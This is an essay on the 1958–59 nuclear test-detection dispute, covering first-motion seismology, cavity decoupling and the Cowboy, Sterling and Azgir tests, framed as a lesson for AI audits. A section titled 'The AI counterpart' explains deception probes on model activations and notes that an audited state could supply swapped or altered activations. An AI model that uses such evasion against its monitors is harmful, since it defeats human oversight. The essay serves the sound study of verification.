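# Cavity decoupling and the fragility of agreed detection methods: what the 1959 seismic dispute implies for AI audits

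## What the Geneva experts agreed in 1958, and what an agreed AI audit would be

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and six other countries met in Geneva and agreed on a system for detecting secret nuclear tests, including tests deep underground. Diplomats began negotiating a test ban that October on the basis of this agreement. By early January 1959, the United States had told the Soviet Union that new measurements showed underground explosions were harder to recognize than the experts had supposed. Soon afterwards Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, argued that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would hardly shake the ground at a distance. Nobody built the system, and the treaty the powers signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

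Rivals who distrust each other can sometimes adopt an agreed method, which is a detection or audit procedure that both sides accept as the basis for judging compliance. Its value depends on how well a determined cheat can evade it, and people keep learning more about evasion after the agreement is made. States could face the same problem with artificial intelligence if they ever agree to judge one another's AI models by examining what goes on inside them.

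### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

If a bomb explodes deep enough underground to keep its radioactive products in the rock, distant observers have little evidence of it except the shaking of the ground. The fastest part of that shaking is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. If enough stations record when it arrives, seismologists can work out where it started. Slower waves follow, but *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) points out that the negotiators of this period hardly considered them for telling explosions from earthquakes.

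Two measures of size matter here. Yield is the energy of the explosion itself, in kilotons (kt) of TNT. Magnitude describes the seismic signal, on a logarithmic scale where one unit means a tenfold change in amplitude. Seismologists connect the two with a formula of the form

m = a + b log Y

where m is magnitude, Y is yield in kilotons, and a and b have to come from experience with explosions in that kind of ground. The ground matters a great deal. Magnitude 4.75 turned out, decades later, to correspond to about 10 kt in the wet tuff (compacted volcanic ash) of the Nevada test site, and to only about 2.5 kt at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. In 1958 nobody was in a position to know this.

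Detecting an event is much easier than identifying it as an explosion or an earthquake. In early 1958 the American detection network could detect underground explosions of 10 kt or more with at least 90 percent certainty but could not identify them as nuclear, according to an assessment circulated in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. Earthquakes made identification difficult. *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, a secret American study by Brown and Bethe from before the conference, estimated that about 2,500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union produced signals like that of a 1 kt explosion.

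The best available way to tell explosions from earthquakes was "first motion." An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the first pulse of its P-wave pushes the ground up at every station. An earthquake pushes in two quadrants and pulls in the other two, so at some stations the ground should first drop.

One clear downward first motion is enough to identify an event as an earthquake, since an explosion should not produce one. Upward motion at every station is weaker evidence of an explosion, because the stations may all lie where the earthquake pushed outward, or background noise may have hidden the downward pulses. An event with no clear downward motion therefore remains a suspected explosion.

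### The conference and its three designs

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing a public controversy. The United States wanted working controls before any ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the controls, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted in May 1958. The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August. James Fisk, an American physicist, chaired a Western team that included British, French and Canadian scientists. Yevgeny Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Soviet delegation, which was joined by delegations from Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

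John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, told the press that the American experts had a "purely scientific technical job" and that he foresaw no need for political guidance. But they needed it, because no feasible system could detect every explosion and somebody had to decide how large a test the United States could risk missing. According to Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, the administration never chose a figure, and the question fell to the delegation in Geneva.

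The experts could combine sound waves, radio signals and samples of radioactive debris to detect explosions in the air and the oceans. Only the seismic method worked deep underground, and it determined how many stations, or "control posts," the whole system needed.

Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts. He spaced them to pick up the sound of atmospheric explosions and expected existing earthquake observatories to help with the underground ones. The Western scientists calculated that these posts alone would detect and identify 5 percent of underground explosions at 1 kt, 50 percent at 5 kt and 90 percent at 20 kt.

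Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter (Albert's brother), started from the performance they wanted. They required that five posts record the direction of first motion, with 90 percent success at 1 kt, and arrived at about 650 posts worldwide. Fedorov made it clear that Moscow would not accept this.

On 5 August Sir William Penney, who headed the British scientists, presented a compromise. It used the American style of analysis but aimed to distinguish explosions from earthquakes well from 5 kt upward, which reduced the total to 160 to 170 posts on land, plus about ten ships. A quarter as many posts over the same area would be roughly twice as far apart, so much of the reduction came from no longer trying to identify small explosions.

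Fisk then suggested that the experts send their governments all three designs, with the strengths and limits of each. Fedorov would agree only to a report with one design. Fisk also tried to find out from Washington whether Penney's system was an acceptable risk, but could not get an answer. On 11 August, after unrecorded informal meetings, the two sides settled on a system close to Penney's. Sending only one design seems to me the most consequential choice of the conference, because it gave the governments one set of performance figures instead of several levels of risk to choose from.

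### What the Geneva system promised

The Geneva system would have put 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff. Posts would be about 1,000 km apart in earthquake-prone areas and about 1,700 km apart in quieter parts of the continents. Each would run a small array of about ten seismometers. Adding their records together strengthens a wave that reaches all of them and partly cancels local noise. This makes it easier to detect the first motion of a P-wave, which can be very faint.

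The Geneva experts said their system would "identify as being of natural origin about 90 percent" of continental earthquakes with signals equivalent to 5 kt, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to 1 kt. People often shorten this to the broader claim that the system "identifies 90 percent of 5 kt events." The 90 percent figure covers only earthquakes and does not measure the share of secret explosions that the system would expose. A well-hidden explosion would be left among the earthquakes that the posts had failed to identify.

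The experts expected 20 to 100 unidentified earthquakes a year at 5 kt or above. Richards and Zavales attribute the low figure to the Soviet side and the high one to the American side, so the range reflects a disagreement more than a margin of error. If a tenth of all earthquakes that size went unidentified, the Soviet side was assuming a total of 200 a year and the American side 1,000.

On-site inspection was meant for events that seismic records could not identify. The records would place an event within about five miles, and a team would then search for fresh tunnels, excavations or signs of instruments, and drill for radioactive rock if necessary. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for readers in US intelligence, Scoville acknowledged that without such visits, deep explosions even of high yield could always pass as earthquakes. He still thought the system was an adequate deterrent,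 because no violator could feel safe if inspectors visited the unidentified larger events and a random selection of smaller ones.

The experts concluded that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, with the capabilities and limitations they had set out (quoted in Barth, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*). The next day, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on their report, and the draft treaty that the Soviet Union later introduced relied on the same network. Both governments had thus taken up the method as the basis for a treaty, though neither had yet made a binding commitment.

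### One explosion and a short list of tricks

Nearly all the direct evidence on underground nuclear explosions came from a single test. On 19 September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7 kt device, in a Nevada mesa, 800 feet from the nearest surface. It was the first underground nuclear explosion to fully contain its radioactive products. Its planners wanted to know whether they could test weapons without fallout. Seismologists who tried to record it were volunteers, working without government money.

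Stations out to about 650 miles picked up the shot, and so did two beyond that, the farthest near Fairbanks, Alaska, some 2,350 miles away. But the seismologists knew the shot was coming. Jacobson and Stein doubt that anyone in Alaska would otherwise have noticed the signal, and Richards and Zavales report many wiggles of similar size on the same day's record. Inspection looked no easier, since investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had gone off took more than two months to find radioactive material from it.

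One explosion also cannot show how the signal grows with yield. Brown and Bethe relied on quarry blasts, which suggested that amplitude rises as the 1.2 power of the energy, while theory suggested the square root. For a bomb ten times the size of Rainier, the quarry rule gives a signal about 16 times as strong, and the theoretical rule gives one about 3 times as strong. Brown and Bethe knew that their preferred rule had to fail at some yield, since at about 100 kt it would imply that all of the bomb's energy became seismic waves, and they urgently called for experiments.

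Specialists outside government also disagreed. In June 1958, a Senate subcommittee published replies from 35 seismologists, geophysicists and geologists. Some held that underground explosions were detectable, some that only certain ones were, and some that nobody could yet say. Robert Bacher, one of the American delegates, later told officials that seismology was still largely in its infancy, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The Panel on Seismic Improvement, a group of experts that the White House convened after the conference, observed that the system placed "principal reliance" on one phenomenon, the direction of the first P-wave.

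The conference did discuss deliberate evasion, so Edward Teller's complaint that it had not done so at all is wrong if taken literally. Teller, a weapons physicist and leading opponent of a test ban, wrote that in a contest with the police "the bootlegger has a great advantage." Scoville describes Western scientists rejecting the use of existing Soviet observatories because a host could so easily falsify its own records. Swapping a few wires on a seismograph reverses the recorded motion, which makes an explosion look like an earthquake. The experts also argued at length over whether a tester could shield a bomb so that it gave off no telltale radio signal. An American cited a success with shielding, then had to admit, to Soviet amusement, that the shield had been 75 feet of earth. Harold Brown listed further ways to make an explosion hard to identify.

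Teller's criticism was stronger on how little weight these matters received. Jacobson and Stein found that the final report mentioned them only in passing. The tricks that the experts considered properly mostly involved tampering with an instrument or blocking a non-seismic signal. Weakening the seismic signal at its source would do more damage to detection, because underground tests gave no other signal to rely on.

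American scientists had also considered this. Before the conference, a working group of the National Security Council warned that the recorded signal might understate the true yield if the explosion passed its energy poorly to the surrounding rock. Brown and Bethe suggested that a large excavated chamber, perhaps in a salt dome, might cut the energy reaching distant stations tenfold, so that a 5 kt test would look like a 0.5 kt one. They doubted that this would work as well at 50 kt, given the cost and the danger of collapse, and they listed chamber design among the subjects that needed experiments before an agreement or as part of one. Yet in Geneva Bethe presented a paper arguing that nobody could significantly weaken the seismic waves by "decoupling" an explosion from the rock, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier suggestion. The delegates left with a reassuring calculation that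 no experiment had tested.

Scoville was reassured that the Soviet delegates had pressed for a system sensitive down to 1 kt, which would be odd for a government planning secret tests. That is fair evidence about Soviet intentions in the summer of 1958, but a treaty would have had to work for years, even if governments changed their minds or physicists found something new.

### The AI counterpart

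A modern AI model is a neural network, a long series of calculations arranged in layers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. A large model produces thousands of them at each layer for every fragment of text it handles. Anyone who runs the model can record them all, but a person reading them sees only lists of numbers.

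A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from those numbers. Suppose the property is deception. The researchers record activations while the model gives answers they know to be honest and answers they know to be deceptive. They then fit a formula, in the simplest case a weighted sum

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where the a's are activations and the w's and b are chosen so that deceptive answers score high and honest ones low. Applied to a new answer, the probe gives a score, and the researchers pick a threshold above which they treat the answer as suspect.

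An interpretability audit assesses a model using its internal workings as well as its outputs. It may use probes, trace which parts of the network produce a behavior, or alter those parts and observe what changes. This approach is attractive because a model that answers honestly only when it recognizes a test may give an examiner the same answers as a model that is always honest, and any detectable difference between them may be internal.

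An AI audit resembles seismic monitoring in that an examiner has to use an indirect signal to separate rare violations from many innocent events. A deception probe, for example, might react to fiction, role-play or an honest discussion of lying. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a hundred, and a model gave a million harmless answers a day, auditors would have ten thousand false alarms to investigate each day.

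A probe, however, has weaker support than first motion, which had a physical basis because explosions push outward. A probe begins as a correlation in a set of examples, so its makers have to show separately that it detects deception and not something else that accompanied deception in those examples.

Two states that had promised not to deploy models that deceive their overseers could use such an audit to check compliance. They would have to agree on which models it covered, who could record the activations, what inputs to use, which probe and threshold to apply, and how many errors to tolerate. They would also need a rule for following up suspicious results, much as the Geneva experts' plan relied on inspections. If they accepted the audit as evidence, a clean result would count in the other state's favor and a suspicious one would justify further questions, but neither would have to count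 as proof.

They would also face the problem of the swapped wires. The state under audit would probably control the computers, and could supply activations from a different model or from an altered copy of the right one. Even an audit that worked perfectly in a cooperative laboratory would need some assurance that the activations came from the model in question.

Rival states have not jointly accepted an interpretability audit as a basis for judging compliance, so AI has no equivalent of the Geneva system. There is still time to try to defeat the candidate methods before any state signs an agreement.

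## How a large cavity muffles an explosion

The Geneva experts had planned for bombs buried like Rainier, with rock close around them. In March 1959 Albert Latter and three colleagues at RAND calculated how much a large chamber around the bomb would weaken the seismic waves. This effect is called cavity decoupling. It is usually measured by the decoupling factor, which is how many times weaker the signal is than the signal from a tamped explosion (one packed tightly in rock) of the same yield.

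Magnitude is logarithmic, so a decoupling factor D lowers it by log₁₀ D. A factor of 70 lowers it by about 1.85 units, and the factor of 300 that Latter predicted would lower it by about 2.5. Most measured factors have fallen between 10 and 120.

### Rock that breaks and rock that springs back

A tamped nuclear explosion starts at enormous pressure, directly against the rock. It melts the nearest rock and sends out a shock wave that crushes or permanently deforms the rock farther away. The shock weakens as it spreads until, at a distance called the elastic radius, the rock springs back after it passes. Beyond that distance, it travels as an ordinary seismic wave. Meanwhile, hot gas at the center keeps pushing until the forces balance, as *Spherical Wave Propagation in Elastic Media and Its Application to Energy Coupling* (Larson, 1979) explains. The surrounding rock ends up permanently farther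 out than it was.

In a large enough cavity the rock never reaches that breaking point. Most of the energy heats the gas and raises its pressure. *Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing* (National Research Council, 2012) gives a pressure of up to 100 times atmospheric for a 1 kt explosion in a salt cavity about 25 meters in radius, a kilometer down. The load is heavy, but it spreads over the whole wall, and the salt can carry it elastically. The wall moves outward a little and would move back if the pressure fell. Seismologists call such an explosion "fully decoupled," although even an elastic push on the wall sends out seismic waves.

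At low frequencies, the strength of the distant signal depends on how far the explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward, which can be expressed as a volume. For a tamped explosion the volume is

4πr²d

where d is the lasting outward displacement of rock at a distance r. For a cavity it is

3(γ − 1)W / 4μ

where W is the energy released, μ is the stiffness of the rock (its shear modulus) and γ is a property of the gas, about 1.2 in these calculations. Murphey (1960), in *Particle Motions Near Explosions in Halite*, gives Latter's formula for the decoupling factor, which amounts to the first volume divided by the second. If the two explosions are in different kinds of rock, the formula also multiplies by the ratio of the speeds of sound.

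*Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, written for the Panel on Seismic Improvement, reports that the 1.7 kt Rainier explosion displaced rock 110 meters away by 15 centimeters. Over a sphere of that radius, the displaced volume is almost 23,000 cubic meters. Using Murphey's figure for the stiffness of salt, the same energy released in a salt cavity would displace only about 110 cubic meters. The ratio is a little over 200, and it rises because sound travels faster in salt than in Nevada tuff. Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, put the decoupling factor at about 300 for a cavity in salt or hard rock. The panel, using rougher assumptions, had estimated 700.

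The radius of the cavity does not appear in the formula. If the radius doubles, the gas fills eight times the volume, so its pressure falls to one eighth. But the wall has four times the area and, under a given pressure, moves outward twice as far, so these effects cancel exactly. The cavity therefore has to be large enough to keep the rock elastic, but making it larger than that does not muffle low frequencies any further.

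### How large is large enough

Rock is strong when squeezed and weak when stretched. The weight of the rock above squeezes the rock around a cavity, while the gas inside stretches it, much as air stretches the skin of a balloon. If the stretching wins, cracks can open and the wall gives way much further than the elastic theory allows. Latter's criterion limits the pressure on the wall to half the pressure from the overlying rock:

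p ≤ 0.5 ρgh

where ρ is the average density of the rock, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth. The half leaves a margin, partly because the explosion also sends a shock through the gas, which strikes the wall and reflects from it. For salt a kilometer down, the limit works out at a little over 100 atmospheres.

The pressure is proportional to the yield divided by the cavity's volume, so the volume has to grow in step with the yield. At this depth in salt, Latter stipulated 70,000 cubic meters per kiloton. Berkner's panel had assumed a more cautious 50 atmospheres and arrived at 150,000 cubic meters, which is consistent, since about half the pressure requires about twice the volume. The radius of a spherical cavity of volume V is

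a = (3V / 4π)^(1/3)

which gives about 26 meters for 1 kt. For 100 kt the volume is 7 million cubic meters and the radius about 119 meters. The radius grows only 4.6 times for a hundredfold increase in yield, which can make large explosions look deceptively manageable, because the amount of rock to remove still grows a hundredfold. Latter reported that construction engineers considered a 100 kt cavity feasible. The largest known decoupled nuclear explosion, at Azgir in 1976, was no more than a tenth of that yield, and its cavity was too small to meet the criterion.

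The criterion treats the rock as a uniform elastic solid, but real rock has joints and cracks. Berkner's panel wrote that it was "entirely ignorant" of how often cracks would occur, and that only experiments could establish how much pressure a wall would withstand.

### Cowboy: chemical explosives in a salt mine

The first experiments, Project Cowboy, used conventional explosives about 800 feet down in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, one of the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, ran them, and the Sandia Corporation, where Murphey worked, measured the motion of the salt close to the explosions. Published accounts disagree about the date of Cowboy, and the National Research Council gives 1959 in one passage and 1961 in another. Murphey's log of the shots shows that the first charges went off on 17 December 1959 and the last on 4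 March 1960.

Of the 17 shots, eight were in two spherical cavities, 12 and 30 feet across, and nine were tamped charges for comparison. Charges ranged from 20 to about 1,900 pounds. Most cavity shots were matched by a tamped shot of nearly the same size in the same salt, so the scientists could compare the two signals without relying on a theory of how signals grow with yield. No later test of decoupling with nuclear explosives had this advantage.

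According to Latter, the tamped signal was about 120 times as strong as the signal from a cavity large enough to satisfy the elastic condition. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* (Herbst, Werth and Springer, 1961) gives a factor of 100, based mainly on instruments roughly three and four miles away.

The measured 100 or 120 can't be compared directly with the predicted 300, because the tamped explosions were in different rock. The prediction compared a cavity in salt with a tamped explosion in tuff, because Latter had worked from Rainier, which was in tuff. Cowboy compared salt with salt. Latter explained the gap by supposing that a tamped explosion shakes the ground two or three times as hard in tuff as in salt.

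This explanation is reasonable, but Cowboy could not confirm it because none of its shots were in tuff. The "two or three" comes only from dividing the prediction by the measurement. The theory's prediction for salt against salt is a better test. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities*, Livermore's report on the experiment, gives that prediction as 132. The measured factor was over 100.

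Murphey had hoped to test the theory more directly by measuring d, the lasting displacement in Latter's formula, but this proved very hard. At about 80 feet from a tamped charge of 1,000 pounds, the salt moved outward by roughly 0.04 inches and then most of the way back, and the gauges could not reliably measure how much displacement remained. In one record, the salt appeared to have ended up closer to the explosion than it started. Using his best figure of 0.012 inches, Murphey calculated a decoupling factor of 80. From the peak motions, he estimated that distant instruments would measure a factor of 40 to 100.

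### Cavities that were too small

Cavities too small to keep the pressure within the rock's elastic limit still muffled explosions surprisingly well. Some scientists had conjectured that decoupling would vanish once the pressure exceeded that limit. To test this, the Cowboy team fired a 929-pound charge in the smaller sphere, where the pressure was about 15 times too high for the elastic condition. Latter reported that the decoupling factor fell only to about 30. A 1,902-pound charge in the same sphere roughly halved that factor.

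Other estimates for the same shots differ somewhat. Herbst, Werth and Springer give factors of 30 and 10 for overdriven cavities (those too small for their explosions). In *Calculations on Seismic Coupling of Underground Explosions in Salt*, Heusinkveld (1981) estimates from the seismic data a factor of about 20 for the first shot and 10 for the second. Even a factor of 10 lowers the magnitude by a full unit, so the cavities did partly decouple the explosions.

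Latter argued from this result that a 20 kt explosion in a cavity that met the elastic condition for only 1 or 2 kt would still be too quiet for the Geneva system to detect. He recognized that Cowboy had used conventional explosives, but thought that nuclear ones would be, if anything, easier to muffle, because their initial burst of pressure on the wall would pass more quickly, before the cavity had time to respond. In a further RAND study, *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*, Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960) calculated that an overdriven cavity about a kilometer down in salt would muffle an explosion at least as well as the cavities in the overdriven Cowboy shots had.

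Murphey was more careful and thought that only nuclear explosions could show how well nuclear explosions would decouple. A tamped nuclear explosion starts at a far higher pressure than a chemical one, and the starting pressure rises with the yield, so nuclear explosions of different sizes are not scaled copies of one another. Inside a cavity, the pressure from a nuclear explosion would also rise and fall differently. Both differences affect the ratio that defines the decoupling factor.

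Soviet scientists ran their own chemical tests in the summer of 1960, in a uranium mine in Kirghizia (now Kyrgyzstan). Murphy, Kitov and colleagues reanalyzed the records in *Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities* (1996). The series had 10 tamped and 12 cavity explosions of 0.1 to 6 tons, all in limestone. For 1 ton in a cavity 2.88 meters in radius, the peak displacement was about a tenth of that from a tamped shot. This result shows the effect in a different rock from Cowboy's, but it is hard to compare with Cowboy's factor of 100 because the cavity was probably somewhat too small for full decoupling and the instruments were all within about 250 meters.

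### Sterling and Azgir

The United States finally tested the theory with a nuclear explosion in 1966. Two years earlier it had fired Salmon, a tamped 5.3 kt device, in a salt dome in Mississippi. Salmon left a cavity about 17 meters in radius, more than 800 meters underground. The 1966 test, Sterling, was a 0.38 kt explosion in that cavity.

Calculations shortly before the test gave a decoupling factor of about 125. The National Research Council puts the observed value at 72 ± 8, though Heusinkveld uses about 54. Salmon had 14 times the yield of Sterling, so calculating the factor requires first estimating how strong a tamped 0.38 kt explosion would have been in the same place.

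Sterling's yield was 1.8 times what Latter's criterion allowed, and the original analysis gave the impression of a badly overdriven cavity. Denny and Goodman (1990) reexamined the records in *A case study of the seismic source function* and found that the explosion was nearly fully decoupled. They concluded that a larger cavity would not have raised the decoupling factor above about 70, so Latter's criterion was stricter than it needed to be. They also found that the salt had behaved inelastically out to about 80 meters, well beyond the wall, so the picture of a perfectly elastic wall was too simple.

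Sterling showed that an explosion of 0.38 kt could be muffled by a factor of about 70. People have often applied that factor to much larger explosions, as if a 70 kt test could pass for 1 kt, but the National Research Council points out that Sterling did not establish this.

The only evidence from a much larger explosion comes from Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. In 1971 the Soviet Union fired a tamped 64 kt device nearly a kilometer down in a salt dome there, and in 1976 it fired an 8 to 10 kt device in the resulting cavity. The first explosion had a magnitude of 6.06 and the second 4.06, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the second.

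These two magnitudes give the decoupling factor. If the signal is proportional to yield, a tamped explosion of 8 to 10 kt at Azgir would have had a magnitude of about 5.2. The actual explosion was 1.1 to 1.2 units lower, a factor of 12 to 15. With Sterling's factor of 70, a 10 kt explosion would have had a magnitude of only 3.4.

The Azgir cavity was undersized, though by less than its low decoupling factor might suggest. It was about 74 meters across and held about 210,000 cubic meters, whereas Latter's rule calls for 560,000 to 700,000. It was therefore overdriven by about three times, compared with about fifteen for the first overdriven Cowboy shot.

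| Explosion | Yield relative to Latter's limit | Measured decoupling factor | Reduction in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy, adequate cavity | within the limit | 100 to 120 | 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Cowboy, 929 pounds | about 15 times | 20 to 30 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Cowboy, 1,902 pounds | about 30 times | 10 to 15 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Sterling | 1.8 times | 54 to 72 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Azgir | about 3 times | 12 to 15 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

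The Azgir test is strong evidence against Latter's claim about the 20 kt explosion. He had expected an overdriven nuclear shot to be decoupled at least as well as the Cowboy shots, but this one was decoupled less than the 929-pound charge despite being much less overdriven. The National Research Council concludes that in salt the decoupling factor drops steeply once the pressure on the wall is between one and two times the pressure from the overlying rock, or two to four times Latter's limit. An overdriven explosion can still be partly decoupled, but for nuclear explosions the effect seems to weaken much faster with rising pressure than the chemical tests suggested.

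Azgir is a single explosion, so it is uncertain how far this generalizes. The 64 kt blast that made the cavity may also have weakened its walls. Heusinkveld could not firmly conclude whether mined cavities muffle better than blast-made ones, because nobody knew how much such a blast weakens the salt. But Sterling was also in a blast-made cavity, and its decoupling factor was several times higher, so weak walls are unlikely to fully explain Azgir's lower factor.

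The National Research Council's list of known decoupled nuclear explosions has only one other candidate, Mill Yard, a small American test in soft Nevada rock in 1985. Seismologists disagree on how far it was decoupled. Cowboy, Sterling and Azgir were all in salt, so nearly everything known about nuclear decoupling in other rocks comes from calculation.

### Why the calculations came out too high

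The computer models repeatedly overestimated decoupling. Before the Sterling test, they predicted a decoupling factor of about 125, but the observed factor was 72. Modelers then adjusted their codes to match that result and applied them to Azgir, where the codes predicted 50 to 65 instead of the observed 12 to 15. The adjusted codes still misrepresented how salt behaves under a heavier load.

The most likely reason is that the models treated salt as stronger than it is around a real cavity. Laboratory samples from the site had a shear strength of 32.6 megapascals, but Heusinkveld's code reproduced the motions near Salmon only when he reduced this to 8, about a quarter. In weaker salt, the region of permanent deformation extends farther and the explosion passes more energy into seismic waves.

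Even this strength was too high for the cavity shots. Salt flows slowly under pressure, and Heusinkveld's calculations showed it creeping inward around a new cavity before any explosion. He supposed that this movement had weakened the salt further, so he halved its assumed strength again, to 4 megapascals. His calculated decoupling factor for Sterling then fell from 108 to 65, much closer to the 54 he took as the measured value. But he chose the lower strength because it improved the agreement, so the result is weak evidence that the model was right.

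The models also needed to represent the cavity pressure more realistically. In Latter's theory, the pressure jumps to a new value and stays there. In Cowboy's larger sphere, a charge of about 1,000 pounds produced a first pulse of around 900 pounds per square inch, followed by weaker ones as the shock bounced back and forth. A tenth of a second after the explosion, the pressure had fallen to about 90. When Heusinkveld used a steady pressure, his calculated ground motions for several Cowboy shots were far smaller than the measured ones. Including the bouncing shocks brought his calculations closer to the measurements.

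The National Research Council quotes the subtitle of a paper by the modelers Peter Goldstein and Lewis Glen, "Simulation is easy. Prediction is difficult!" A tester who had used these codes to plan the Azgir explosion would have had the same trouble, expecting a signal about a quarter as strong as the one that reached the stations.

### Why high frequencies give more away

All the factors given so far apply to fairly low frequencies. Decoupling becomes less effective at higher frequencies, mainly because a cavity is a smaller source of waves than the broken zone around a tamped explosion.

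A source of radius a radiates well up to a certain frequency, called the corner frequency, and less and less above it. For a spherical source it is roughly

f = c / 2πa

where c is the speed of sound in the rock. For a cavity of 26 meters in salt, with c at about 4.4 kilometers per second, this comes to about 27 hertz (cycles per second). Scaling Denny and Goodman's result for Sterling up to 1 kt gives a similar 25. For a tamped explosion the relevant radius is the elastic radius, which is much larger, so its corner frequency is much lower.

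The National Research Council reproduces calculations for a 10 kt explosion in which the tamped signal begins to fall off at 2 hertz and the decoupled signal at 12.5 hertz. Between those frequencies, the tamped signal shrinks while the decoupled one stays nearly steady, so the decoupling factor drops from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 hertz. For 1 kt, the factor drops at higher frequencies, to 30 at about 15 hertz and 10 at about 25 hertz.

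The shocks bouncing inside the cavity make the effect stronger. Larson calculated that a single brief spike hitting the wall at the start, at about 20 times the steady pressure, changes the low frequencies very little because it ends before a slow wave can respond. At the highest frequencies, the spike makes the signal roughly 20 times as strong as steady pressure alone would.

Cowboy offers some direct evidence. The seismic data gave a decoupling factor of 20 to 30 for the 929-pound shot. Accelerometers, which respond most to rapid motion, were mounted about 650 feet from that shot and its tamped partner and showed a factor of only four or five.

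High frequencies die out as waves travel through the Earth, so only stations close enough to record them can use this weakness of decoupling. Berkner's panel noted that the Geneva system would have to rely on signals from more than 2,000 kilometers away, and that at this distance stations could easily receive only frequencies below 1 hertz. Decoupling works at full strength at those frequencies.

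## How the 1958 consensus came apart

The Geneva experts' agreement began to break down within five months. For most of 1959, politicians argued in public about new measurements from underground tests in Nevada, while many of the scientists worried more about Latter's theory, which was still secret.

### Three explosions instead of one

In the autumn of 1958 the United States hurried through a last series of tests, Hardtack II, before the treaty negotiations opened on 31 October. Eight of the tests were underground, but only two, Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (19 kt), gave enough seismic data to judge the Geneva system.

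Seismologists used Logan and Blanca to recheck the magnitude of Rainier, the explosion on which the experts had relied. The experts had put it at 4.25 by averaging the readings from seven nearby stations. According to Jacobson and Stein, this average ignored three other stations within the same distance that had recorded nothing. Leaving out such stations tends to overstate a signal, because the stations that receive it most strongly are the most likely to record it. For Logan and Blanca, the original seven stations gave magnitudes of 4.6 and 5.0, while all seventeen available stations gave 4.4 and 4.8. The seven stations evidently read about 0.2 too high, so the seismologists lowered Rainier's magnitude to 4.06.

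Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so even this modest change meant that about twice as many earthquakes a year would resemble an explosion of any given yield. First motion also looked harder to read, because the analysts now thought the first pulse had to be three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice as strong as the experts had assumed. If noise hides the first upward push from an explosion, an analyst may mistake the downward swing that follows for the first motion and classify the explosion as an earthquake.

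On 5 January 1959 James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, gave these results to Semyon Tsarapkin, his Soviet counterpart. The Americans now believed that the Geneva system would reach its promised 90 percent at about 20 kt instead of 5 kt. They also expected at least ten times as many unidentified earthquakes at 5 kt and above. The number would grow tenfold if there were twice as many earthquakes and the unidentified share rose from 10 percent to 50 percent.

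Later that month, Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who led the evaluation, gave a Senate subcommittee a higher estimate of 700 to 3,000 unidentified events a year worldwide, compared with the Geneva experts' 20 to 100. Richards and Zavales report that he placed 100 to 500 of these events in the Soviet Union and China, though Jacobson and Stein give the upper figure as 600.

The evidence for all this was thin. The scientists who first briefed the negotiators in Geneva in late November thought the changes were within experimental error, and the stated margin of error on Rainier's magnitude was twice the size of the correction. Some members of the President's Science Advisory Committee, which approved the new conclusions, later felt they had acted too hastily. The estimates now drew mainly on three explosions instead of one, but all three were in the same kind of rock at the same site.

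Tsarapkin refused to discuss the data. Two Soviet scientists objected in *Pravda* that the Americans had not used the seismographs specified in Geneva, which was true, although no station in the world had them yet. Tsarapkin's better argument was that scientists would always be finding something new, so the negotiators needed a fixed basis, and the control organization could deal with new findings once it existed. But the Americans were no longer willing to sign a treaty on that basis.

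### What the Berkner Panel could repair

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, had already asked Berkner's Panel on Seismic Improvement to find ways to restore the system's performance without adding manned posts. The panel first met on 6 and 7 January 1959 and expressly left concealment out of its preliminary report.

One remedy was to put 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10. If the noise at each instrument were independent, this would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Neighboring instruments pick up some of the same noise, so the panel expected a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Even the low end of that range would make up for the stricter rule on first motion, which called for a signal 1.5 times as strong.

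The panel also suggested looking at the slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface, since in early records these waves differed between earthquakes and explosions. It estimated "conservatively" that this method would identify a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more. Placing seismometers at the bottom of deep boreholes, away from the noise at the surface, might improve the detection of small signals tenfold.

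The most powerful remedy was a network of unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake-prone regions. A 1 kt explosion would give a readable first motion at about nine of them, and the panel's final report estimated that the network could identify 98 percent of events of that size. But the network would need about 35 unmanned stations for every manned post, and somebody would have to visit each station every month or two. The Soviet Union was already reluctant to admit foreigners to 15 or 20 posts.

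In its final findings, in March 1959, the panel compared the system before and after improvement, without counting the unmanned stations:

| Unidentified earthquakes a year, worldwide | 5 kt and above | 10 kt and above | 20 kt and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | not given | not given |
| After the Nevada data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| With larger arrays and other improvements | 300 | 40 | 15 |

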